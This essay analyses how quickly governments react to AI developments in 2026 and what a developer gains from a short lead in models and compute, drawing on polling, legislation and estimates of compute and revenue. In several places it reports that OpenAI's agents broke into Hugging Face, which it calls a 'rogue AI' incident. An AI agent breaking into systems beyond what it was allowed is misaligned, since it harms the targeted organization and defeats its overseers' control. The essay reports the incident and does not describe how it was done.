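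| ChatGPT, China | 4 | 7 | None needed | 8 to 9 |
| ChatGPT, European Union | 2 | 4, in Italy | 18 | 26 for the first bans, 32 for general-purpose models, 60 to 68 for high-risk uses |
| New York's RAISE Act introduced (March 2025) | | | 9 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Under 1 | 2 | None after 8 | 2, lifted after 18 days |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July 2026) | Under 1 | 2 to 3, a voluntary accord | None after 5 | None after 5 |

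In the United States, President Biden spoke about the risks of AI in April 2023 and signed an executive order that October. By January 2024 the largest developers had to report to the government on their models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, the first state law aimed at frontier developers, took effect 37 months after ChatGPT's release. China's internet regulator was much faster. It published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and brought the final rules into force by mid-August, without needing a legislative vote.

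The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and the law was signed more than three years after the proposal. Most of the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment went from proposal to law in only eight months and took effect days before that deadline. It delayed these duties to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

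New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it about three months after its introduction, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a modified version six months later. The duties begin in January 2027.

The three older cases make government look faster than it usually is, because most alarming events lead to no law. In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax revealed that hackers had taken the personal data of nearly 150 million Americans, and seven years later Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

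### Why the older cases were fast

The 1937 deaths came from Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibiotic that its maker had dissolved in a toxic liquid without testing it. American law did not require safety tests. A bill to replace that law had been before Congress since 1933, and the deaths gave its supporters the votes they lacked. President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938, five years after the first bill, and drug makers immediately had to show that new drugs were safe.

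The creation of NASA was quick for different reasons. Congress built it around an existing federal agency, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had about 8,000 employees and several laboratories. The law also provided money and contracts and restricted almost nobody, so no industry had much reason to oppose it.

After Lehman Brothers failed, Congress approved $700 billion to rescue the banks within 18 days, because the financial system seemed likely to collapse otherwise. Congress took 22 months to pass new rules for the banks. One of these, the Volcker rule, restricts banks from trading for their own profit, and banks did not have to comply with it until 2015. Regulators had to write the details, and the banks had a strong incentive to dispute them.

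A law on frontier AI would resemble the drug law and the bank rules more than the creation of NASA, because it would restrict companies that have the money to resist it. The time it took to pass, whether eight months or 80, would depend a good deal on Congress having a finished bill when the shock came.

### Policy windows and sudden jumps

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews with people in and around the American government, explains why finished bills matter. Kingdon describes three "streams" that move mostly independently: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have been refining for years, and political conditions such as the public mood and control of Congress. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, and an advocate with a proposal ready can get it adopted. Windows soon close, often because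 officials feel they have dealt with the problem or because something else takes their attention.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied the same process over decades in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and found that policy usually changes very little for years and then changes a great deal at once. In one of their examples, nuclear power, a small group of officials, legislators and companies controlled policy while the public thought of reactors as clean and modern. Once people began to associate reactors with danger, opponents took the dispute to courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress, and the group lost control.

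Their later work on the federal budget shows the pattern in spending data. If many small, independent influences caused the changes in each program's spending, the yearly changes would form a bell curve. Instead, far more programs barely change, and far more change enormously, than a bell curve would predict. One explanation is that passing a law requires agreement from many people, any of whom can block it, so pressure for change builds without visible effect until it is strong enough to overcome all their opposition.

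If this is right, the average speed of lawmaking is a poor guide to how quickly the law will respond to AI. Congress will most likely pass nothing in any particular three months, but a long period without a law is weak evidence that the next shock won't produce one.

Lawmakers now recognize many problems with AI and have many proposals for addressing them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports, transparency rules and a "kill switch" among the leading ideas in Congress, with no consensus on which could pass. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers also disagree on whether a federal law should override state laws, which can defeat a bill even when everyone accepts the rest of it. Democrats will control Congress from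 January 2027, but Trump, who dislikes anything that might slow the industry, can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

### A capable model or a visible accident

If greater capability is enough to make governments act, a developer can prompt a political response by releasing a better model, but if governments respond mainly to accidents, the developer has much less control over when and how they respond.

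ChatGPT is the best evidence that a capability gain can change public opinion without a disaster. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). But ChatGPT was free and open to anyone, while almost nobody outside a few partner organizations could use Mythos Preview, a much larger advance. Mythos Preview worried the Treasury within weeks, but the only binding act that followed, the June export order, came after Amazon reported a specific flaw in the safeguards of Mythos Preview's successor.

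Members of Congress have responded faster to accidents. The House's "kill switch" bill appeared by 23 July, within days of the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). That month Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was also negotiating a safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. People who knew about the talks said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation over fears that AI was getting out of control, according to a Semafor report relayed by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A resignation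 is easy for a voter or a senator to understand, though it is neither a new capability nor an accident.

Capability is still an indirect cause, since weaker agents could not have broken into Hugging Face. Developers that advance capability therefore make sudden political change more likely, but mostly by making accidents more likely. A company that cares about safety can hardly plan to gain influence through accidents.

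Legislators may also stop wanting advice from a company responsible for an accident. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, called for developers to pay for the damage their agents cause. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also said "no, no, no" to proposals he said AI executives supported, including an exemption from antitrust law and a role in writing the rules. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear.

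The hearing did not settle what to do next. Republicans disagreed with one another, and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the uses of AI as well as the concerns. Hawley had outlined a liability bill but given no date for introducing it. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) notes wider support for a modest request from METR president Chris Painter that the government and developers tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work.

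### What changed in the polls

By late 2026 most Americans were worried about AI and wanted the government to do more about it. Most of them had been worried since 2023, but during 2026 they came to rank it as a more important issue.

| Question | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 52% in 2023 | 52% in June 2026 | None |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years (Pew) | 64% in 2024 | 71% in June 2026 | +7 points |
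| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October 2026 | +6 points |
| AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator) | 7% in December 2025 | 21% in October 2026 | +14 points |

The latest figures from Pew Research Center come from 3,488 adults (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The results on AI as a priority come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

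A simple calculation shows how much more the change in priority matters. Suppose that people who put AI in their top five are as likely as everyone else to want more regulation. Then the share of Americans who both want regulation and care enough to rank it highly rose from about 4 percent to 14 percent:

0.07 × 0.60 ≈ 0.04

0.21 × 0.66 ≈ 0.14

If opinion alone had changed, the share would have risen by less than half a point. Almost all of the increase came from people who now rank AI as a more important issue. These are also the people politicians have to worry about, because someone who wants regulation but never thinks about it will vote based on other issues.

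Most of AI's rise as a priority also came late. It gained only four points between December and August, although those months included Mythos Preview, the suspension of Fable 5 and the attack on Hugging Face. It then gained ten points by early October. In those weeks OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra, Congress questioned the company about the attack, and several AI executives called for slower progress. We can't tell from the polls which of these mattered most, but they suggest that a stronger model by itself did little to raise AI's priority in the spring.

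AI still ranks far below the issues that usually decide elections. In the October survey, it ranked with crime and taxes, while 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a separate AP-NORC survey in which living costs also ranked well ahead of AI. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that the economy was the top issue for voters of both parties.

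Pew's national average has stayed flat, but since 2023 concern about AI has risen from 46 to 56 percent among Democrats and fallen from 59 to 49 percent among Republicans. Most of the change is among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. If this continues, AI could become another issue on which each party opposes whatever the other proposes, making a bipartisan law harder to pass even as more people want one. In Navigator's polling, majorities of both parties still want more regulation (74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans).

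Some of the highest figures for public concern depend on how the question is worded. In a September poll, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an October survey, respondents instead rated the risk of human extinction, and only 33 percent called it high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People can reasonably be somewhat concerned about a risk they think is low.

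Support for regulation also seems to depend on how the question is worded. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent favored requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That was 20 points more than wanted "more regulation" in the Navigator survey, perhaps because "standards" sounds better than "regulation". In Georgia, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly 70 percent of 1,000 likely voters thought the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. Offering self-regulation as the alternative probably raised the figure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64 percent of the 2,140 adults AP-NORC surveyed in late September said AI development in the United States was too fast, while only 8 percent said it was too slow.

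People have little trust in AI developers. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 percent had a lot. When Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts and 21 percent chose AI companies. Many people also doubt politicians, and 39 percent told AP-NORC that neither party could handle AI well.

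A developer can still use public opinion when it wants what the public already wants. Anthropic's support for outside testing is closer to what the 86 percent want than its competitors' preference for light rules. But these polls give no sign that people distinguish between companies, and nothing suggests they would trust a developer more for having the best model. An argument for independent standards might even persuade more people if it came from someone who doesn't run an AI company.

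### Data centers

Officials can respond quickly to opposition to data centers when they already have the power to block them. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centers. Texas runs most of its own grid, so it could do this without waiting for Congress or federal energy regulators. Worries about the power supply and anger among residents were both reasons for a pause, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

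About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centers anywhere in the country, and more oppose them in their own communities, according to an October survey described by The Pulse of NH. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech article that relays the Washington Post's account of the same survey of over 2,500 people, reports that 76 percent of Democrats and about half of Republicans oppose new centers. Majorities in both parties oppose them in their own area. Data centers became an issue in the races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan, and some Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump over the issue.

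People who like AI products can still dislike the data centers that run them. Julie Durham, a Georgia Republican who jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that data centers were "necessary evils" and that she didn't want them to become as common as Dollar General stores. Georgians who opposed new centers mainly cited the environment, neighbors' quality of life, and water and electricity use. Few of these complaints concern what a model can do, so a developer can't answer them by releasing a better one.

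The politics of data centers is also simpler than politics in Washington. A data center's neighbors bear the noise and worry about their utility bills, while most of the benefit goes to users and shareholders elsewhere. A single utility regulator or county board may be able to block a data center by refusing permission, whereas an AI safety law needs majorities to vote for something new.

A pause on approvals makes the news before it affects compute. Sites already running keep running, and a site approved in August 2026 would often take one to three years to open. Suppose a developer has two gigawatts in use and expects to open a third gigawatt in 18 months. A six-month pause on that project would not affect the developer's capacity for the first 18 months, but would then leave it one-third below plan for six months. Moving the project to a state that was still granting approvals might shorten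 the delay, though the developer would need new land, and transformers are hard to move.

Local opposition to data centers works against the claim that capability brings compute. A better model attracts more customers, the developer orders more data centers to serve them, and more communities have a reason to object. The opposition affects every developer that wants to build, so one company's commercial success can also delay its rivals' access to compute.

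### Acting within days

Legislatures are slow, but presidents and ministers can act in an afternoon. In June 2026 the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's best models three days after their release, and in 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG the day after Lehman failed. A critical period might consist largely of emergencies, so a defender of the claim can reply that the long delays in the table's last two columns don't matter much.

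Executives act this quickly only when they have a legal power to use. In June the government had to rely on export rules, which did not directly let it judge whether the model was safe. The July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down frontier models (Sweezy, 2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*). If Congress passed this bill or a similar one before the next emergency, the government would not have to wait for legislation and could issue an order within hours.

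Quick government actions are easy to undo, and some aren't binding. The Fable order lasted 18 days, and Biden's executive order lasted 15 months. The September accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed that description, saying companies could stop being morally bound. A developer that relies on a friendly official also depends on that official staying in office and remaining friendly.

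In an emergency, officials don't have time to find out whom to believe, so they turn to people they already know. Andy Jassy's call to the Treasury secretary in June is the clearest example, and his access came from Amazon's size and its long dealings with the government. A developer that finishes a better model a month before the crisis can't build such a relationship in time. One that has tested models with an agency for three years might be heard even if its latest model is only the third best.

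Mythos Preview is a partial exception, since it got officials to listen to Anthropic within weeks despite the company's dispute with the administration. When a model creates an urgent problem, officials need to talk to its developer even if they dislike it, though they may listen mainly on technical facts.

Companies can also choose which part of government to take their case to, much as the opponents of nuclear power did. OpenAI joined the White House accord on 29 September, and its chief executive did not attend the Senate hearing the next day. The White House wanted the companies to regulate themselves, while the subcommittee's chairman wanted to make them liable. All the large developers could choose the friendlier venue, whether or not they had the best model.

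The older cases may also be a poor guide because AI could change politics. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, argues that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before. He is fairly pessimistic about rules within countries and more pessimistic about rules between them, since no world government exists to enforce those. He also wants societies to "build the brakes" early, so they can slow AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears.

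His argument is a good reason to doubt any forecast that Congress will move at its usual pace. But even if political will changed suddenly, Congress would still need a finished proposal, as the 1938 drug law shows. Senate staff, academics, small nonprofits and developers well behind the frontier can all write bills.

### What fits within each period

The next table assumes that the clock starts when a startling model or an accident becomes public.

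| Time from the event | Likely | Possible after a severe shock | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Calls to officials, hearings, new bills, voluntary pledges | Orders under existing powers, emergency spending, a pause on local permits | A new law that restricts developers |
| 12 months | An executive order, and a state law if a bill is already moving | A federal law based on a finished bill, or a new agency built from an old one | Detailed federal rules in force |
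| 36 months | State duties in force, and the first duties under a large new law | Federal rules with staff to enforce them | A complete system for high-risk uses, or a treaty that countries can enforce |

In a three-month critical period, almost the only possible response is for current officeholders to act under existing laws. Public opinion can shift in that time, as it did in autumn 2026, but the next election may be two years away. Twelve months might be enough to pass a law if most of the work was done before the shock. In 36 months, a determined legislature can pass a law and start to enforce it, although the EU did not manage this for high-risk uses, even with a law already proposed.

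The new Congress meets in January, so a federal law signed next summer would come about a year after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, slightly longer than the law that created NASA took. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. A narrow law on reporting incidents looks more likely to pass that quickly than a licensing system or Hawley's liability rules. It would require the least of companies, several senators from the September hearing already support the idea, and Trump would find it harder to describe as holding back the industry.

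## What a lead of a few months buys

A hypothetical developer could finish its next model three months ahead of every rival, or spend those months on safety work and finish when they do. Figures from 2026 allow a rough estimate of what it would give up by choosing the safety work.

### Turning months into compute

A three-month lead is like having 1.3 to 1.6 times the effective compute if algorithms improve three- to sixfold a year, and the developer has this advantage even before the lead earns any money. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a rate of 2.8-fold a year, which gives just under 1.3 times.

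That range leaves out the growth in chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has a broader estimate. It calculates that the leading American developers' 16-fold compute advantage over Chinese ones should be worth a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* At that rate, a three-month lead is equivalent to having 1.9 times the compute.

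A developer needs many extra chips to extend its lead even slightly. At the same rate, 10 percent more compute would put it about two weeks further ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, which implies that 10 percent more is worth two to four weeks.

### The calculation

The developer in this example resembles Anthropic in late 2026. The estimate assumes that:

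- It has 4 million H100-equivalents and will triple them within a year, for an average of 7.3 million.
- While it leads, its run rate grows by an extra $7 billion a month. Anthropic managed this in October 2026, if Opus 5.5 explains all of its faster growth.
- A rival catches up after three months, but the new customers stay.
- Two-thirds of the extra revenue is available for renting chips, at $11.20 an hour for a GPU that does the work of 2.5 H100s.
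- Its algorithms would otherwise become three times as efficient each year.

After three months the developer has an extra run rate of $21 billion. Over the first year it collects about $18.4 billion more than it otherwise would, and can spend $12.3 billion of that on chips:

$12.3 billion ÷ ($11.20 × 8,760) ≈ 125,000 GPUs ≈ 310,000 H100-equivalents

310,000 ÷ 7.3 million ≈ 4 percent

Four percent more compute is worth about six days of lead.

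The better model also speeds up research. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in November and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. If AI caused all of it, and Anthropic's models gained 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index that year, each point made research about 5 percent faster. This falls within the range of 3 to 9 percent implied by the staff survey. Three months of progress is 3.75 points, so research would run about 19 percent faster while the lead lasted:

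3^(0.25 × 0.19) ≈ 1.05

That is 5 percent more effective compute, or about another week. The developer therefore earns roughly 13 extra days from a lead of 91.

The table shows what the developer gets if the lead begins on the first day of the critical period. The political figures are generous guesses. Having the best model plausibly changed only one federal decision about Anthropic in 2026, the early return of Mythos 5, and it moved that return up by only four days.

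| Channel | 3-month period | 12-month period | 36-month period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead itself | 1.3 to 1.6 times the effective compute, throughout | The same, for 3 of the 12 months | The same, for 3 of the 36 months |
| Research speed | 5% more effective compute by the end | 5%, until rivals copy the methods | Almost nothing by the end |
| Rented chips | 4% more compute | 4% | 4% in the first year, less later as the total grows |
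| New capacity | None | Almost none | 10% more compute from the second year |
| Access to officials | 5 points more likely to change a given decision | The same, while the lead lasts | The same, while the lead lasts |
| Law | None | Less than 1 point more likely to get a law it wants | 1 or 2 points |

The figure for new capacity assumes that the developer spends the extra $14 billion a year on long contracts and that its compute budget has reached $140 billion by then. That budget is twice what Anthropic has committed to pay in the year to September 2027. The legal figures are low because a developer in second or third place can also draft a bill or testify in support of one.

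If the critical period lasts three months, nearly all the value of a lead is in the lead itself. The chips and research it brings add too little or arrive too late to matter much. Over a longer period they can matter more, but rivals also have time to catch up.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes the assumptions and shows how many extra days of lead the developer would earn in the first year.

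| Change | Extra days |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| The new customers leave over the three months after a rival catches up | 9 |
| Rented chips cost $7.80 an hour | 16 |
| Each index point speeds up research by 3% | 11 |
| Each point speeds it up by 9% | 21 |
| Each point speeds it up by 19% | 42 |
| Rivals need 12 months to catch up | 43 |
| Rivals need 12 months, and each point speeds up research by 19% | 157 |

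The result depends mainly on how much a better model helps researchers and how long the developer has that model to itself. Chip prices and customer loyalty hardly affect it. In the last row, the lead produces a further lead longer than the original within a year, so it would grow by itself.

The last row doesn't describe 2026. The 19 percent figure assumes that AI's whole benefit to Anthropic's staff came from the most recent models and that the staff judged it correctly. A different developer also took the top place on the index about every seven weeks. But even if secrets leak at once, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a company that immediately understood a rival's new method would still need a training run of perhaps three months to use it. Epoch AI also expects AI's help with research to matter much more within a few years, because the companies with the most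 compute can run more of the best models. A developer should therefore take the last row more seriously the later the critical period comes.

### Leads gained early

A developer that gains its lead 18 months before the critical period has time to sign contracts and receive the chips. But its rivals will have matched its model long before the period begins, leaving it only the compute it bought with revenue from the lead. If the customers stay and their spending doesn't change, the developer will start the period with about 10 percent more compute, and its original three-month lead will have shrunk to two weeks.

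But if customers' spending tripled in the meantime, as OpenAI expects its own revenue to do in 2027, the developer would have 30 percent more compute, which is worth about five weeks. If the customers had left, it would have no extra compute. Customer retention therefore largely determines what an early lead is worth, though it barely affects the value of a late one.

An early lead also gives a developer more time to build relationships with officials, but these relationships depend more on years near the frontier than on three months in first place. Revenue does too, since Anthropic's ninefold growth in 2026 came from a series of good models. A developer has a much stronger reason to avoid falling far behind for years than to finish any one model three months sooner.

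### Reasons to stay in front

Anthropic's main argument for being at the frontier is that it can lead competitors to adopt responsible practices, and this argument doesn't depend on chips. Amodei says that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He also expects competitors to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

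In 2025, Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reported that Amodei hoped Anthropic's growing size would help him influence the industry's direction. The company's revenue run rate was then nearly $4.5 billion. By October 2026 it was 18 times higher, and rivals were responding to him. When he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, OpenAI promised within days to do the same. The calculation above leaves out this kind of influence, which can take effect even within a short critical period.

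It is less clear that this influence requires a lead. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to its first safety policy when Anthropic was a much smaller company. A rival can take notice when a good recruit goes elsewhere, whether to the best developer or the second best. A lead of a few months probably adds some influence, but much less than being a frontier company rather than one nobody wants to join.

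Another argument is that scarce compute favors the developer with the best model. When every chip is in use, the developer whose model earns the most per chip can pay the highest rent. It takes chips from its rivals, uses them to train an even better model, and then outbids its rivals by a wider margin. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose about fivefold between early 2025 and mid-2026, so it is realistic that a better model would let a developer pay more for chips.

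The later steps are too weak. On generous assumptions, a three-month lead rents 4 percent more compute, and extra compute brings diminishing returns. Gundlach and colleagues use a standard formula for how a model's prediction error falls with training compute:

error = 1070 × compute^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of training removes. A tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining error by about 30 percent, while a 4 percent increase cuts it by about 0.6 percent. The paper concludes more broadly that models trained on small budgets eventually approach the best ones, even if the richest companies keep increasing their spending exponentially. It presents this as less certain for models that learn from trial and error or from their own output, as many frontier models now do, and small differences in error could matter more when models compete. Even so, to sustain a lead by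 themselves, rented chips would need to gain a developer about 90 days every three months, but they gain it six days in a year.

### Reasons to spend the lead

Some of Anthropic's critics argue that a developer's material gains from reaching powerful AI first will be short-lived unless it uses them to stop others from building something reckless. The calculation supports the claim that the gains are short-lived, since an extra $21 billion of run rate translates into only a few days or weeks of lead.

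A developer could achieve more by using up its lead on safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that it normally gives a tenth of its research compute to safety. If it gave all of it to safety for three months, it would do as much safety computing as it normally does in 30 months. Research would advance by less than that, because some experiments depend on the results of others and capability researchers would need time to learn safety work. But the developer could start immediately, without waiting for customers or chip deliveries.

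The developer might also lose less than three months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives results from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research sets a developer back much more, by about two weeks by the time AI can fully automate the research. A wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back about two months. These model estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest that the time lost depends more on which work a developer pauses than on how long it pauses.

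Racing can also make other companies less careful. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarizes a formal model, developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, of companies that divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety is highest when one company is far enough ahead to be careful without losing its lead. It is lower when companies are level, and it can be especially low when one has a small advantage, because the others may give up safety to catch up. A three-month lead is probably small in this sense. The model doesn't support helping whoever is behind, though, since that usually increases the pressure on the leader. Its results also depend on how quickly safety becomes more expensive as performance improves, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

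Mowshowitz thinks the safety standards Anthropic calls "the top" are woefully inadequate, so he considers it a bad trade to speed up the race in order to spread them. Someone who thinks those standards are nearly good enough could accept the same facts and reach the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard safety is, which better figures on revenue or chips won't settle.

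Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a deal with China. If safety is as hard as he believes, one developer's lead is also far too short to achieve it, and three months of safety work would matter mainly as an example or a bargaining signal. That work would be more useful in itself if particular problems, such as weak protection against theft, could be solved in a few months.

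### What the call to slow down implies

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that developers had to slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He now calls models a "gold mine" of evidence on how to build AI well. He also believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety.

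That shows more about how much he values time for everyone than about how much he values being ahead of OpenAI. If all developers slow down equally, nobody's lead changes, and he says a coordinated plan would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead. The only step Anthropic took alone in September was admitting the evaluators, which need not slow its models at all. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set standards together without waiting for legislation because "passing laws can take time."

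Amodei's November announcement is more informative because Anthropic acted without its rivals. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using new frontier models to build better ones. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He acknowledged that continuing smaller-scale research would offset part of the delay.

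If he is right about the size of the sacrifice, he values six weeks of safety work more than half of a three-month lead. If the AI Futures Project's model is right, he gave up very little. In either case, the 14-day wait is the more interesting concession, because it limits the use of better models in research, which is the only way a lead might grow.

Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice earlier, when it held Mythos back from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's October statement that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Its run rate still rose from $9 billion at the end of December to over $47 billion in late May, though it might have grown faster with Mythos on sale.

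### Restraint and credibility

A developer might gain more influence by giving up a lead than by keeping it. When a company warns that AI is dangerous but keeps building it as fast as possible, listeners can reasonably wonder how worried it is. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win regulation that suited the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere, but a company can show its sincerity more convincingly by turning down money than by publishing an essay.

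Restraint also means more from a company that is ahead, because a fifth-place developer that calls for a slowdown is asking the others to wait for it. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and a stronger show of restraint by its leader wouldn't meet that objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares.

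Restraint also has to be visible to outsiders to build trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November training date or will see the new start. The company's prospectus had also listed the delay as a risk to investors a month earlier. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, which suggests investors didn't regard six weeks as a serious loss, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. Embedded evaluators could make later delays easier to verify.

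The response so far has come mostly from other developers. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September proposal while the American and Chinese governments rejected it. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes Trump's reason, "whoever wins AI wins." Restraint therefore seems to have about the same limits as capability, in that it can get a company a hearing but can't make a president want something he opposes.

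### Countries

The claim looks stronger for countries than for companies, because the gap in chips is much larger and governments can maintain it. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lead China by 12 to 24 months in 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers and prevented them from training on American models' answers.

In that argument, access to chips is mainly a cause of better models, not a result of them. American companies and their allies can buy advanced chips, and Chinese companies mostly can't. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms and eventually better models. The American advantage in chips comes from decades of work by chip designers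 and toolmakers in several allied countries, and from export controls that began before ChatGPT came out.

The size of the lead fits this explanation. A 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of 13 months, but Chinese models have trailed by about seven. The Institute for Progress attributes roughly 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", because followers also save money by buying older training data and copying methods others have proven.

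Smaller differences in compute explain much less. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 times as much compute as Anthropic, which at the same rate should have put it two and a half months ahead. But Anthropic had the better models for much of the following spring. Talent, research choices and release dates can outweigh a gap of that size between two American developers, but they are unlikely to outweigh a 16-fold gap.

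Export policy can change a country's lead far more than one developer's decisions can. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, which would shorten America's lead by at most about three days. It also cites projections that selling advanced chips to China could cut America's advantage in new compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. If its advantage in total compute fell by as much, its lead would shrink by seven or eight months.

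Slowing down can also reduce a country's lead by less than one might expect. At the same rate, American developers would lose a little over three months if they gave up half their compute. ChinaTalk adds that holding finished models back for an extra six months might not shrink the gap at all, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for models to learn from. A single American developer has less protection, because its closest rivals have similar chips and don't depend as much on its releases.

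To some extent, models also help a country get chips. Sales of American models help to pay for American data centers, and the chips in those data centers aren't available to anyone else. A lead might also bring political influence. Anthropic expects a lead to make the United States a more attractive partner, which would enlarge the market for American AI and give Washington leverage over Beijing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead.

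The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents while the United States was ahead, but both countries had reason to want one whoever was leading. Chinese state media described Amodei's proposal to slow down as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so Chinese leaders may see cooperation offered from a position of strength as a trap. The June shutdown of Fable 5 gave Britain, a close ally, a reason to rely less on American models.
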